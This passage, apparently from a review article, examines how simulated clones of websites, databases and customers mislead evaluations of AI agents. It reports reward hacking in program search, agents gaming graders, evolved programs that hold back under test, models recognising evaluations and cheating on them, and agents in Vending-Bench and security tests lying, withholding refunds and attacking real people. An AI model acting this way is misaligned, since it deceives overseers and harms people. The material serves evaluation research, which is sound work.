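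Nobody can calculate the bias directly, since that requires the true best controller. The researchers therefore devised a training method, SPOTA, that estimates a related quantity:

1. Train a candidate controller on a set of randomly drawn settings.
2. Draw several new sets. For each one, start from a copy of the candidate and train it further on that set, which produces a reference controller.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on the reference's own settings, with the same starting positions and sensor noise for both.
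4. Calculate how far the candidate falls behind on average, with an upper confidence limit.
5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise start again with more settings.

If the references do much better than the candidate, the candidate was fitted too closely to the settings it trained on. This check needs a lot of simulation, most of which goes into training references that nobody will deploy.

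The researchers then tested their controllers on two real machines, a tilting plate that has to keep a ball at its center and a cart that balances a pole. Controllers trained with only the manufacturer's settings solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Controllers trained on varied settings worked on the real machines in most cases without further training. This is good evidence for varying the settings but weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because a rival method that varied the settings without such a rule also worked in most cases.

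The estimate applies only to other simulator settings drawn from the same distribution. If no version of the simulator includes network congestion, a policy can pass the test in thousands of versions and still fail on a congested network. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) notes that the overestimate grows when the optimization data come from an environment other than the target.

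### Simulator exploitation

With normally distributed errors, a larger search still produces a better agent on average, though that agent's score tends to be too high. But a larger search can produce a worse agent when a few candidates have very large errors. In the earlier example with var L = var e = 1, suppose one candidate in a thousand contains a trick that adds 10 to its simulated fitness and nothing to its live fitness. A search of 100 candidates finds the trick about one time in ten, and the winner's expected live lead is about 1.6. A search of 1,000 finds it nearly two times in three, and the expected live lead drops to about 1.0.

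Simulator exploitation occurs when a candidate uses a feature of the clone that the live environment lacks, such as a simulated wall that a robot can slide along. Many documented cases in program search involve a closely related weakness, a scoring program that doesn't check whether the candidate did the whole job. Both produce a large positive e(a), and either can arise from a random edit, without any intention to cheat.

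*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the database example. The policies save memory by choosing which of a language model's stored intermediate results to discard. One edit removed the few characters of code that limited how many entries the policy could keep. The policy then discarded nothing, so the model lost no information and the score was excellent. The researchers then added a check on the output before scoring. A policy that selects individual entries must now return exactly the permitted number, with no duplicates, or the evaluator treats the output as invalid.

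Cheng and colleagues met several more cases in their ten searches:

- In one task, a program had to spread the parts of an AI model, called experts, across GPUs so that each GPU had a similar load. A candidate achieved excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The researchers then required at least one working copy of every expert.
- In a task about fitting models into GPU memory, a candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Its code caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit.
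- In Cloudcast, a candidate left out some of the data it was supposed to deliver, which cut the cost by 90%.
- Some candidates in a search for better teams of AI agents skipped a stage of the evaluation and still received high scores.

The memory and Cloudcast exploits occurred when the language model could rewrite the whole file. If the model can edit only a marked section, the memory limit can sit outside that section, where no candidate can change it. But restricted edits limit how original a candidate can be, so Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with them and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They also recommend separate validation workloads, adversarial tests and a penalty on long programs, which lowers the score of candidates that simply list the right answers.

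An exploit can also distort conclusions about the search itself. Oved and colleagues examined 600 runs over five tasks to test whether evolution beats a language model that writes each program independently. In transaction scheduling, one evolutionary method appeared to be 5.06 times as good for the same amount of computation, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When the researchers credited each run only with programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The audit took about six re-runs per search instead of 200, because it re-ran a candidate only if its score would beat that of the best valid program so far. Recording the number of completed transactions during the search would have made these re-runs unnecessary.

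AI agents that can edit files have further ways to game their scores. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes searches that evolve the code around a language model. In one, the reported score on 30 software security tasks rose from 46.7 for the original agent to perfect, which the paper presents as a case of a search gaming its reward. When the researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, several descendants had the pattern of crashes in the search tasks hard-coded. An agent that can edit its grader's files could go further and change how it is scored. Protection against this has to be outside the evolving code, because the search can change any instructions inside it.

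*Progress over Points* (2025) shows one way to keep programs from improving their results by changing the test. Its programs compete to train a small language model quickly, and they may change any part of the code. When a program runs, the test environment overwrites the settings for the training data, validation data and length of the test passages. It also uses its own formula to measure the model's errors, because some programs had improved their results by changing that formula.

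These safeguards all depend on someone knowing what to protect. The rule about experts, for instance, was added only after a candidate showed that it was missing. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more general defense, in which a separate AI agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the evaluation and judges whether the code really solves the problem. If the agent flags a candidate, the search excludes it as a parent, so later candidates can't inherit its trick.

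A reviewer of this kind has a good chance of noticing that a program schedules only 3 of 300 transactions. It is much harder to notice when a correct program benefits from an unrealistic assumption in the simulator, such as a network that never becomes congested, because the code may look sensible. The reviewer has to work out whether the assumption changes which candidate is best.

### Can language models tell when a flaw matters?

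Hwang and colleagues designed SIRIS, the study that cataloged simulator simplifications, mainly to test this judgment. They used a simulator of a server that runs a language model for many users as the reference, then made flawed copies, each with one changed calculation. For each flaw, they looked for two workloads on which the flawed simulator ranked the same design best, while the reference ranked that design best on one workload and a different design best on the other. They found 29 such pairs, covering seven flaws.

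One of the flaws makes the simulator underestimate how much work a server saves by reusing earlier results. If several requests begin with the same text, a server can process that text once and store the result. The correct simulator counts reusable text in blocks of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), but the flawed one rounds down to multiples of 256 tokens. The table compares two rules for choosing which copy of the server handles a request. One sends the request to the least busy copy, and the other to the copy that has stored results for the longest matching text. Each figure is the delay in seconds that 95% of requests stay within, so lower is better.

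| Workload | Rule | Flawed simulator | Reference simulator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent requests, 576 shared tokens | Least busy | 1.050 | 0.703 | 0.347 |
| Frequent requests, 576 shared tokens | Longest match | 1.597 | 1.233 | 0.364 |
| Less frequent requests, 928 shared tokens | Least busy | 0.326 | 0.230 | 0.096 |
| Less frequent requests, 928 shared tokens | Longest match | 0.552 | 0.180 | 0.372 |

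With frequent requests, the flaw adds about the same delay to both rules, so nearly all of the error is shared and the least-busy rule remains the right choice. With less frequent requests and longer shared text, the error is almost four times as large for the longest-match rule as for the least-busy rule, and the slower rule looks faster in the flawed simulator. So whether an error is shared or specific can depend on the workload as well as on the simulator and the candidates.

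Thirteen models from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families attempted every problem three times. They could read the flawed simulator's code, its predictions and a correct description of the system, but nobody told them that the code contained a flaw. Each model could review its answer after giving it. A model that always followed the simulator would get half of the problems right but never solve both problems in a pair. GPT-6 Astra solved both in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, while every other model did so in fewer than half. When given the reference simulator's files, nearly all of the models chose almost perfectly, so the flaw accounted for most of the difficulty.

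About a quarter of the answers that correctly identified the clone's error still chose the wrong design. Some kept a bad recommendation, and others abandoned a good one. GPT-5.6 Terra found the rounding error in two attempts at the problem with frequent requests. In one, it weighed the lost reuse against the extra load and correctly kept the least-busy rule. In the other, it noted that the error hurt the longest-match rule and wrongly switched to that rule without estimating how much the error hurt it.

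The better answers usually included an estimate. In a problem about moving stored results between GPUs, the flawed simulator did not account for simultaneous transfers sharing a connection. GPT-6.1 Sol recalculated the recommended design's delay as about 3.03 seconds, which matches the reference, and found that the design was still the fastest. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the same design because of "severe contention" without estimating the size of the effect.

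Telling a model to look for errors had mixed results. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code before answering, it named the flaw in 166 of 174 answers, up from 112. It rejected more of the bad recommendations and chose the right design in 59 of those 87 cases, up from 34. But it also kept fewer of the good recommendations, 60 of 87, down from 76. A more specific instruction worked better. In two smaller experiments, the researchers asked models to check whether the flaw affected all candidates equally and whether evidence showed that it overturned the leader's advantage. The models then solved both halves of a pair in 37 of 60 attempts in each experiment, compared with 31 and 30 under the standard review.

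The main limit of SIRIS is that it counts an answer as correct if it agrees with a reference simulator, whose own errors could favor the wrong design on a real server. Hwang and colleagues ran one comparison on real hardware, testing four scheduling policies on two GPUs. Both versions of the simulator had recommended the same policy for a fast first response, and that policy was the fastest in all eight runs. Because the two versions agreed, the comparison could not show whether a model improves real performance by overruling a flawed simulator.

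## How large are the gaps measured so far?

Page images and interaction tests, like those Xie and colleagues used, show how closely a copy resembles the original, but not how much the remaining differences change an agent's score. Measuring that requires running the same agents in both the copy and the original, which few researchers have done. The available comparisons involve AI agents and cover two things developers often simulate: websites and the people who talk to an agent.

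### The same agents on rebuilt and live websites

The main evidence on websites comes from *WebHarbor*, the collection of 153 sites rebuilt by 57 volunteers from 26 institutions. A coding agent tried each planned task in the copy, added the first missing page or function it found, and started again until it could finish. The volunteers also made some tasks harder by adding near misses, such as products that meet every condition but one.

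The team then compared four agents on the copies and on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The two Qwen models are open-weight and differ in size, and Orchard-4B is a small agent from *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents.

| Agent | Live sites | Clones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 | +10.2 |
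| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 | +10.0 |
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 | +4.4 |

All four agents scored higher in the clones than on the live sites, and their ranking stayed the same. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the clones rank agents correctly. Four agents can finish in 24 different orders, so a clone that ranked them at random would get the order right about 4% of the time. But beating chance is easy here, because four of the six pairs of agents are more than ten points apart on the live sites, and almost any test of web skills would probably rank those correctly. A search usually has to choose between much closer candidates. In the clones, the top three agents are within four points of each other. If each score is based on about 600 tasks, chance could easily shift the difference between two agents by two points, so repeating the experiment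 might produce a different order.

The margins between agents changed much more than their order. GPT-5.1 beats the small Qwen model by 11.9 points in the clones but by only 3.3 on the live sites, so a team that replaced Qwen with GPT-5.1 based on the clone results would miss nearly three quarters of the gain it expected. Orchard-4B's lead over GPT-5.1 grows from 3.8 points in the clones to 18.2 on the live sites. The clones raise the average agent's score by about 11 points, and the effect on individual agents differs from that average by about −6 to +8 points.

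The tasks were not strictly paired either. *WebHarbor* says only that the clone tasks came from the same sites. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the same live scores for the two Qwen models, to the decimal, and the same 74.1 for its own agent, so at least some of the live figures probably come from earlier runs. Those runs used a revised WebVoyager with 595 of the original 643 tasks, after earlier researchers had removed impossible tasks and updated old ones. They also used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs.

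*WebHarbor* attributes the gap to changes in the live sites and to access barriers. It found that 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager were out of date, and bot detection blocked 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, another live benchmark. But if the live scores come from the earlier runs, the revised tasks and the browser service had already reduced both problems, which complicates this explanation.

GPT-5.1 loses 25% of its clone score on the live sites, while Orchard-4B, the best agent, loses only 6%. If the only cause were live tasks that no agent could complete, every agent would lose about the same share of its clone score, and the best agent would lose the most points. The uneven losses suggest that either the agents coped differently with the live sites or the researchers tested them under different conditions.

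A difference in scoring methods can also produce a gap of this size. On a separate set of 306 clone tasks, one agent passed 30.0% according to scripts that checked the result and 41.5% according to an AI judge.

Which trials a live score should include depends on its purpose. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests merchants' websites rather than agents, points out that a failure on a live site mixes what the agent couldn't do with what the site didn't allow. Leaving out trials that a site blocked makes sense when comparing the skills of two agents, but those trials should count when predicting how an agent will do after release, because a customer whose agent is stuck at a CAPTCHA doesn't get the order.

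A smaller comparison had similar results. *WebChoreArena* (2025) tests agents on tedious tasks in simulated websites, and its developers also wrote 70 such tasks for real ones.

| Model | Real sites | Clones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.7 | 3.4 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3 | 36.8 | +12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 48.3 | +16.9 |

The models again rank in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in six. Each model's lead over the next is about 40% smaller on the real sites. The two sets contain different tasks, so some of the drop may be only because the real-site tasks were harder. The sample is also small, and GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by just five tasks out of 70.

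### Training in the clones

For anyone evolving agents, it matters more whether improvement in a clone carries over to live sites. *WebHarbor* tested this with reinforcement learning instead of an evolutionary search. The model makes five attempts at each task, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Like evolution, this training favors whatever scores well in the training environment.

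The *WebHarbor* team built on work by Yang and colleagues, who had trained a model with 4 billion weights in two stages. The model first imitated 412 successful attempts by a larger model, then practiced on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. The team started with the model produced by the first stage and used the same training method and reward, but had it practice on 2,288 tasks on 123 cloned websites instead. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed.

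| Version of the model | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | Live average | WebArena (clones) | *WebHarbor* test set (clones) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| After imitation | 60.2 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 26.1 | 29.1 |
| After imitation, then live sites | 74.1 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 |
| After imitation, then clones | 81.2 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 28.8 | 30.0 |

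The live scores in the first three rows come from Yang and colleagues. The *WebHarbor* team measured all the others.

Training in the clones raised the live average by 22 points, from 53.6 to 75.8. This is good evidence that skills learned in a clone can work on live sites, even if differences in testing account for part of the gain. None of the 15 WebVoyager sites had a copy in the training set. Online-Mind2Web is a less independent test because the model was trained on copies of many of its sites, though with different tasks. On 128 information-finding tasks from that benchmark that could be run with every agent compared, the clone-trained model scored 15.1 points higher than the imitation-only model.

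The clone-trained model's lead of 5.2 points over the live-trained model is much less certain. The *WebHarbor* team excluded trials spoiled by obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, but the live-trained model's published scores count them as failures. Yang and colleagues examined 100 of that model's failures and attributed 51 to problems with access or the browsing environment. If that share held on both benchmarks and all such trials were excluded, the model's average would rise from 70.6 to about 83. This estimate is generous because the two teams may define a spoiled trial differently, but it shows that the counting rule could matter more than where the model trained.

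The two teams also used different AI judges for WebVoyager, and the clone-trained model could take up to 50 steps per training attempt, compared with 15 and later 30 for the live-trained one. The *WebHarbor* team trained only one model in the clones, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between training runs.

The last two columns of the table are easier to compare, because one team ran all of those tests. Practice on live sites raised the model's live average by 17 points but lowered its score in both sets of clones. An engineer who tested only in the clones would have kept the imitation-only model and missed the live improvement. Even the clone-trained model, which gained 22 points on the live sites, gained only 0.9 points on the *WebHarbor* test set by the scripted checks, or 6.0 according to the AI judge.

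The most likely reason is the choice of tasks. Nearly a third of *WebHarbor* tasks require a login and more than a third change stored data, while the live benchmarks mostly involve finding public information. When the team switched off automatic login in WebArena, the clone-trained model lost 2.7 points, less than the live-trained model (3.6) or the imitation-only one (4.9). Someone who picks an agent by its scores on the copies may therefore choose the wrong one for a job that is mostly looking things up, even if the copies are accurate.

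Scores can also mislead when agents train on live sites. When Yang and colleagues replaced their AI judge with a weaker one, the model earned higher rewards in training but completed far fewer test tasks.

### People and simulated customers

Many agents work by talking to people, so clones of their environments need simulated people. τ-bench is a widely used set of customer-service tasks for a fictional airline and a fictional retailer. The agent talks to a customer, follows the company's policies, and uses tools to look up and change records. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions. A script then checks whether the database is in the right state.

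In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people online to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any difference in its success rate comes from who played the customers or from chance.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8% in the best case, 14.2 points higher. One reason is that simulated customers are unusually helpful. In a task about returning an air purifier, GPT-4o politely gave a full name and ZIP code in one sentence and finished in three turns. A person doing the same task typed short fragments, couldn't say which order it was, and took eight turns.

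The researchers compared simulated and real customers on four dimensions of behavior:

- Communication style includes the length of messages, politeness and repetition.
- Information pattern covers how much identifying detail a customer gives, and how early.
- Clarification covers questions, expressions of doubt or certainty, and challenges to the agent.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

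Each dimension combines several measures. If a measure has the value M for a simulator and H for people, its similarity score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the two values are equal. For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48.

The overall User-Sim Index is the average of six scores. Four are for the dimensions of behavior. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, at five levels of task difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing separate groups of people in the same way gave a score of 92.7. The gap is largest in communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

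A high index doesn't guarantee accurate success rates, so those need a separate check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of 60.3, but its success rates differed from people's by an average of 8.1 points across the difficulty levels, about as much as one group of people differed from another. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but an average error of 17.2 points. Newer models aren't necessarily more realistic customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, while the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7.

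Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models were poor at following the role-playing instructions, and the models' low index scores support this.

The behavioral measures are fairly crude because they count words and patterns. For instance, the error-reaction score counts frustrated language anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The participants all lived in the United States. They were also acting out a problem instead of having one, which may have made them more patient than real customers.

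The success score is also questionable. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The same check applied to people and simulators, so the gap between them is more reliable than either success rate. Using the simulator's ratings instead wouldn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on human-likeness, and higher on willingness to use it again.

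### Errors by simulator, task and speaker

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on the retail half of τ-bench, at first changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of nearly nine points. If a developer upgraded the simulated customer partway through a search, later candidates could seem much better than earlier ones without any real improvement.

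The researchers then recruited people for 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how many times out of five the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, so the simulated success rate on these tasks is 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the success rate was 45.2%, an average gap of 4.8 points.

That average is small because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. On tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it had completed three times out of five in simulation, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Ignoring direction, the average error across the six levels of simulated success was 15.1 points.

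Part of this pattern may be due to chance, just as the winner of a search tends to have an inflated score. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail it five times in a row about 17% of the time. Tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times will therefore include some where it was unlucky and would do better on a rerun, even with the same simulated customer. When the researchers asked the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They interpret this as a sign that the results depend on the prompt, but with only five runs per task, some tasks would be expected to move anyway. Running the simulation again on the sorted tasks would help show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

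The simulated success rates were also less accurate for some groups of people. The table shows the agent's success rate with each group and the average error of the simulated rates.

| Participants | Success rate (%) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
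| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. But the speakers of Standard American English were all white and the speakers of African American Vernacular English were all Black, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences in success between countries were not significant.

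Real and simulated customers also exposed different weaknesses. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but in only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually at fault, often because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A search that relies on simulated customers would therefore deal largely with the agent's own mistakes and give the agent little practice in helping a confused person.

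Changing the prompt has not solved these problems so far. Asking the simulated customer to be less polite brought its results closer to those of African American Vernacular English speakers and participants in India and Kenya, but further from those of Standard American English speakers and participants in Nigeria. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a more detailed prompt on 50 tasks, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

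### Absolute scores, orderings and trained gains

The website and customer studies both suggest that an agent's absolute score in a clone predicts its live performance poorly. The clone's score is usually too high, by as much as 19 points in these studies, but sometimes too low. The error depends on the agent, the task and the simulator, so developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

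Some evidence supports trusting the order of agents on websites, at least when their scores are far apart and the tasks are similar. The customer studies provide no such evidence, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated some of the simulated conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the most realistic simulators were largely the same as before, but this doesn't show whether those simulators would rank two agents correctly. They may not, because if a simulated customer volunteers every detail at the start, an agent that asks good questions has no advantage over one that doesn't. Two agents could therefore tie in the clone and perform quite differently with people.

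The evidence on gains from training is uneven in the same way. It is clearly positive for websites, but neither customer study trained an agent with simulated customers and then measured its improvement with real ones. The website result also comes from a single small model that still had many basic web skills to learn. Stronger agents have less room for that kind of progress. GPT-6 Astra, for example, already completes 86.7% of the *WebHarbor* test set, so more of any further gain there could come from learning the clones' quirks.

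## Do agents act differently when they can tell the clone from the live system?

Some of a clone's quirks can mislead a tester even if the clone is otherwise accurate. Suppose an evolved eviction policy is given the time each disk read takes. It follows one strategy if the last ten reads all took exactly 100 microseconds, as they always do in the PostgreSQL simulator, and another otherwise. The simulator will only run the first strategy, while the live database will almost always run the second.

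The constant read time is a cue that an agent can use to tell the clone from the live environment. If an agent's behavior depends on a cue found only in the clone, the test measures how the agent behaves when that cue is present.

Let C₁ be the agent's result in the clone, C₀ its result in the same clone with the cue removed, and L its live result. Then

C₁ − L = (C₁ − C₀) + (C₀ − L)

The first bracket is the effect of the cue, and the second is the effect of every other difference between the two environments.

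The eviction policy in this example branches on an input without any concept of a test, and a tester can find the branch by reading the code or varying the read times. An AI agent can instead infer that it is in a test from many weak hints, such as tidy data or a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat. An agent's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test is called evaluation awareness. This is harder to remove than a branch because the agent can use hints it has never seen before, and its behavior may then depend on what it thinks the test is for.

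### Programs that evolved to hold back

Evolved agents can exploit cues that nobody meant to create. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored almost everything they could sense. Food and poison always alternated, so an agent could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last time. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

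Lehman and colleagues also describe a case from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University that was harder to fix. Ofria worked with small programs that copied themselves, with occasional mutations, and competed with each other. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study a different advantage, robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication from speeding up. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted only the mutants that replicated faster than their parents.

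Replication rates held steady at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment gave the programs the same inputs every time. The programs had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop replicating, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because the programs now used the randomness to perform the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then benefit from the task in the main environment, without having to tell the two environments apart. More tests would have helped only partly, since a program that performs the task a tenth of the time still passes five independent tests 59% of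 the time. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any program that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

None of these programs understood what a test was. The test environment eliminated fast replicators and the main environment rewarded them, so the most successful programs replicated slowly in the test environment and quickly in the main one. An ordinary search in a clone neither rewards nor penalizes an agent for behaving differently in the live environment. Such behavior would be rewarded again if a team used a clone to reject agents that break rules, then built new agents from the survivors that earned the most money in live use.

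### Simulated and real vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has used both simulated and live environments. In its simulation, Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine for 365 simulated days. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints, and is scored on the money it has at the end. In a version called Arena, several agents compete.

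Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, while deciding whether to pay a customer, reasoned that it could skip the payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The customer wanted a refund for a defective item, according to Andon Labs co-founder Petersson in *Vending-Bench* (2026). If the agent meant what it wrote, the test shows how it treats customers it believes are simulated, and it may treat real ones differently.

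Andon Labs thinks awareness of the simulation often causes such excuses, but awareness doesn't explain the whole pattern. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and proposed price-fixing, yet refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Simulated fraud would also have harmed nobody. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided acts that are easy to detect. The model's stated principles didn't reliably predict its behavior either. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

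An agent can also withhold a refund without mentioning the simulation. Petersson quotes the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which promised a customer $3.50 and then decided not to pay. It reasoned that every dollar counts and that answering emails takes time, both of which would apply in a real business. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that one of Andon's founders is not sure models separate "simulation" from "real" reliably enough for the distinction to limit what they do.

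Agents in the company's real businesses made different mistakes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven physical vending machines with more than 500 users. The agents were too generous. One sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. They also made things up, but nearly always to please someone. When an Andon employee asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it used Amazon, the agent described a purchasing tool that didn't exist.

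Too much else differed to credit the contrast to awareness. The real machines ran older models, and many of the customers worked at AI companies and tried to trick the agents several times a day. Even two agents in the same real business are hard to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 running a café in Stockholm. GPT-5.5 then replaced it and seemed to do better, but Gemini had faced unusual demand after the café's launch publicity.

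Petersson's team is now trying to combine the two approaches. It copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's full history, and continues running it in simulation. The team used this method after a Gemini agent running a real radio station played a Nazi-era marching song that a listener had requested. The team repeated the request 25 times for each model. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash played it about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. Petersson reports that agents in these copies show much less apparent awareness of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. In a live demonstration, a copied store agent answered that it was running a real store. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent can suspect a test without saying so.

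### How often models recognize a test

Published rates of evaluation awareness vary widely, largely because they measure different things. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model follows its intended goals.

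Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes its tests of the model, gives a lower figure under a stricter definition. An investigator reviews each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the system card for not making clear how these choices differ from what the model would otherwise have done. A model that checked its work twice because it suspected a test could count the same as one that abandoned a plan to cheat for the same reason.

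The table adds AISI's results for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* quotes from that model's system card.

| Model | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness connected to a choice | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | Internal awareness connected to a choice | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Internal awareness connected to a choice | 35% |
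| Opus 5 | Internal awareness connected to a choice | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified an evaluation | 80% |
| Opus 4.6 | Disclosed awareness of being evaluated | 2.3% |

To interpret any of these rates, a tester also needs to know how often the model suspects a test in live use. A model that is suspicious in 96% of tests and 95% of live tasks can barely tell them apart, so its suspicion can't explain much of the difference in its behavior between the two.

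### Suspicion and behavior

A model's silence about being evaluated is poor evidence that it is unaware. Opus 4.6 could identify most evaluations but hardly ever mentioned them. Its predecessor identified fewer (72%) but disclosed awareness more often (11%), so a developer who counted only open remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

An agent's awareness that it is being tested sometimes changes the result. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted the test's answers. A high score obtained this way is weak evidence of the model's ability to search.

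In other cases, a model says it is in a simulation, but this doesn't explain its behavior. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer into approving malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

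Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. Repeating the test won't show which explanation is right, because both predict good behavior in it.

The cues can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude was told during a test that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and Claude broke into other organizations' real systems.

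### Experiments that change only the cue

A tester can measure the effect of a cue by running the same tasks with and without it, keeping everything else the same. With enough runs, any difference in behavior must come from the cue, and that difference is an estimate of C₁ − C₀.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post from November, reports a small experiment of this kind. The task was a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. One version of the prompt began with an extra line, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice chose the line because it had been the most revealing in earlier work, and calls the results very tentative.

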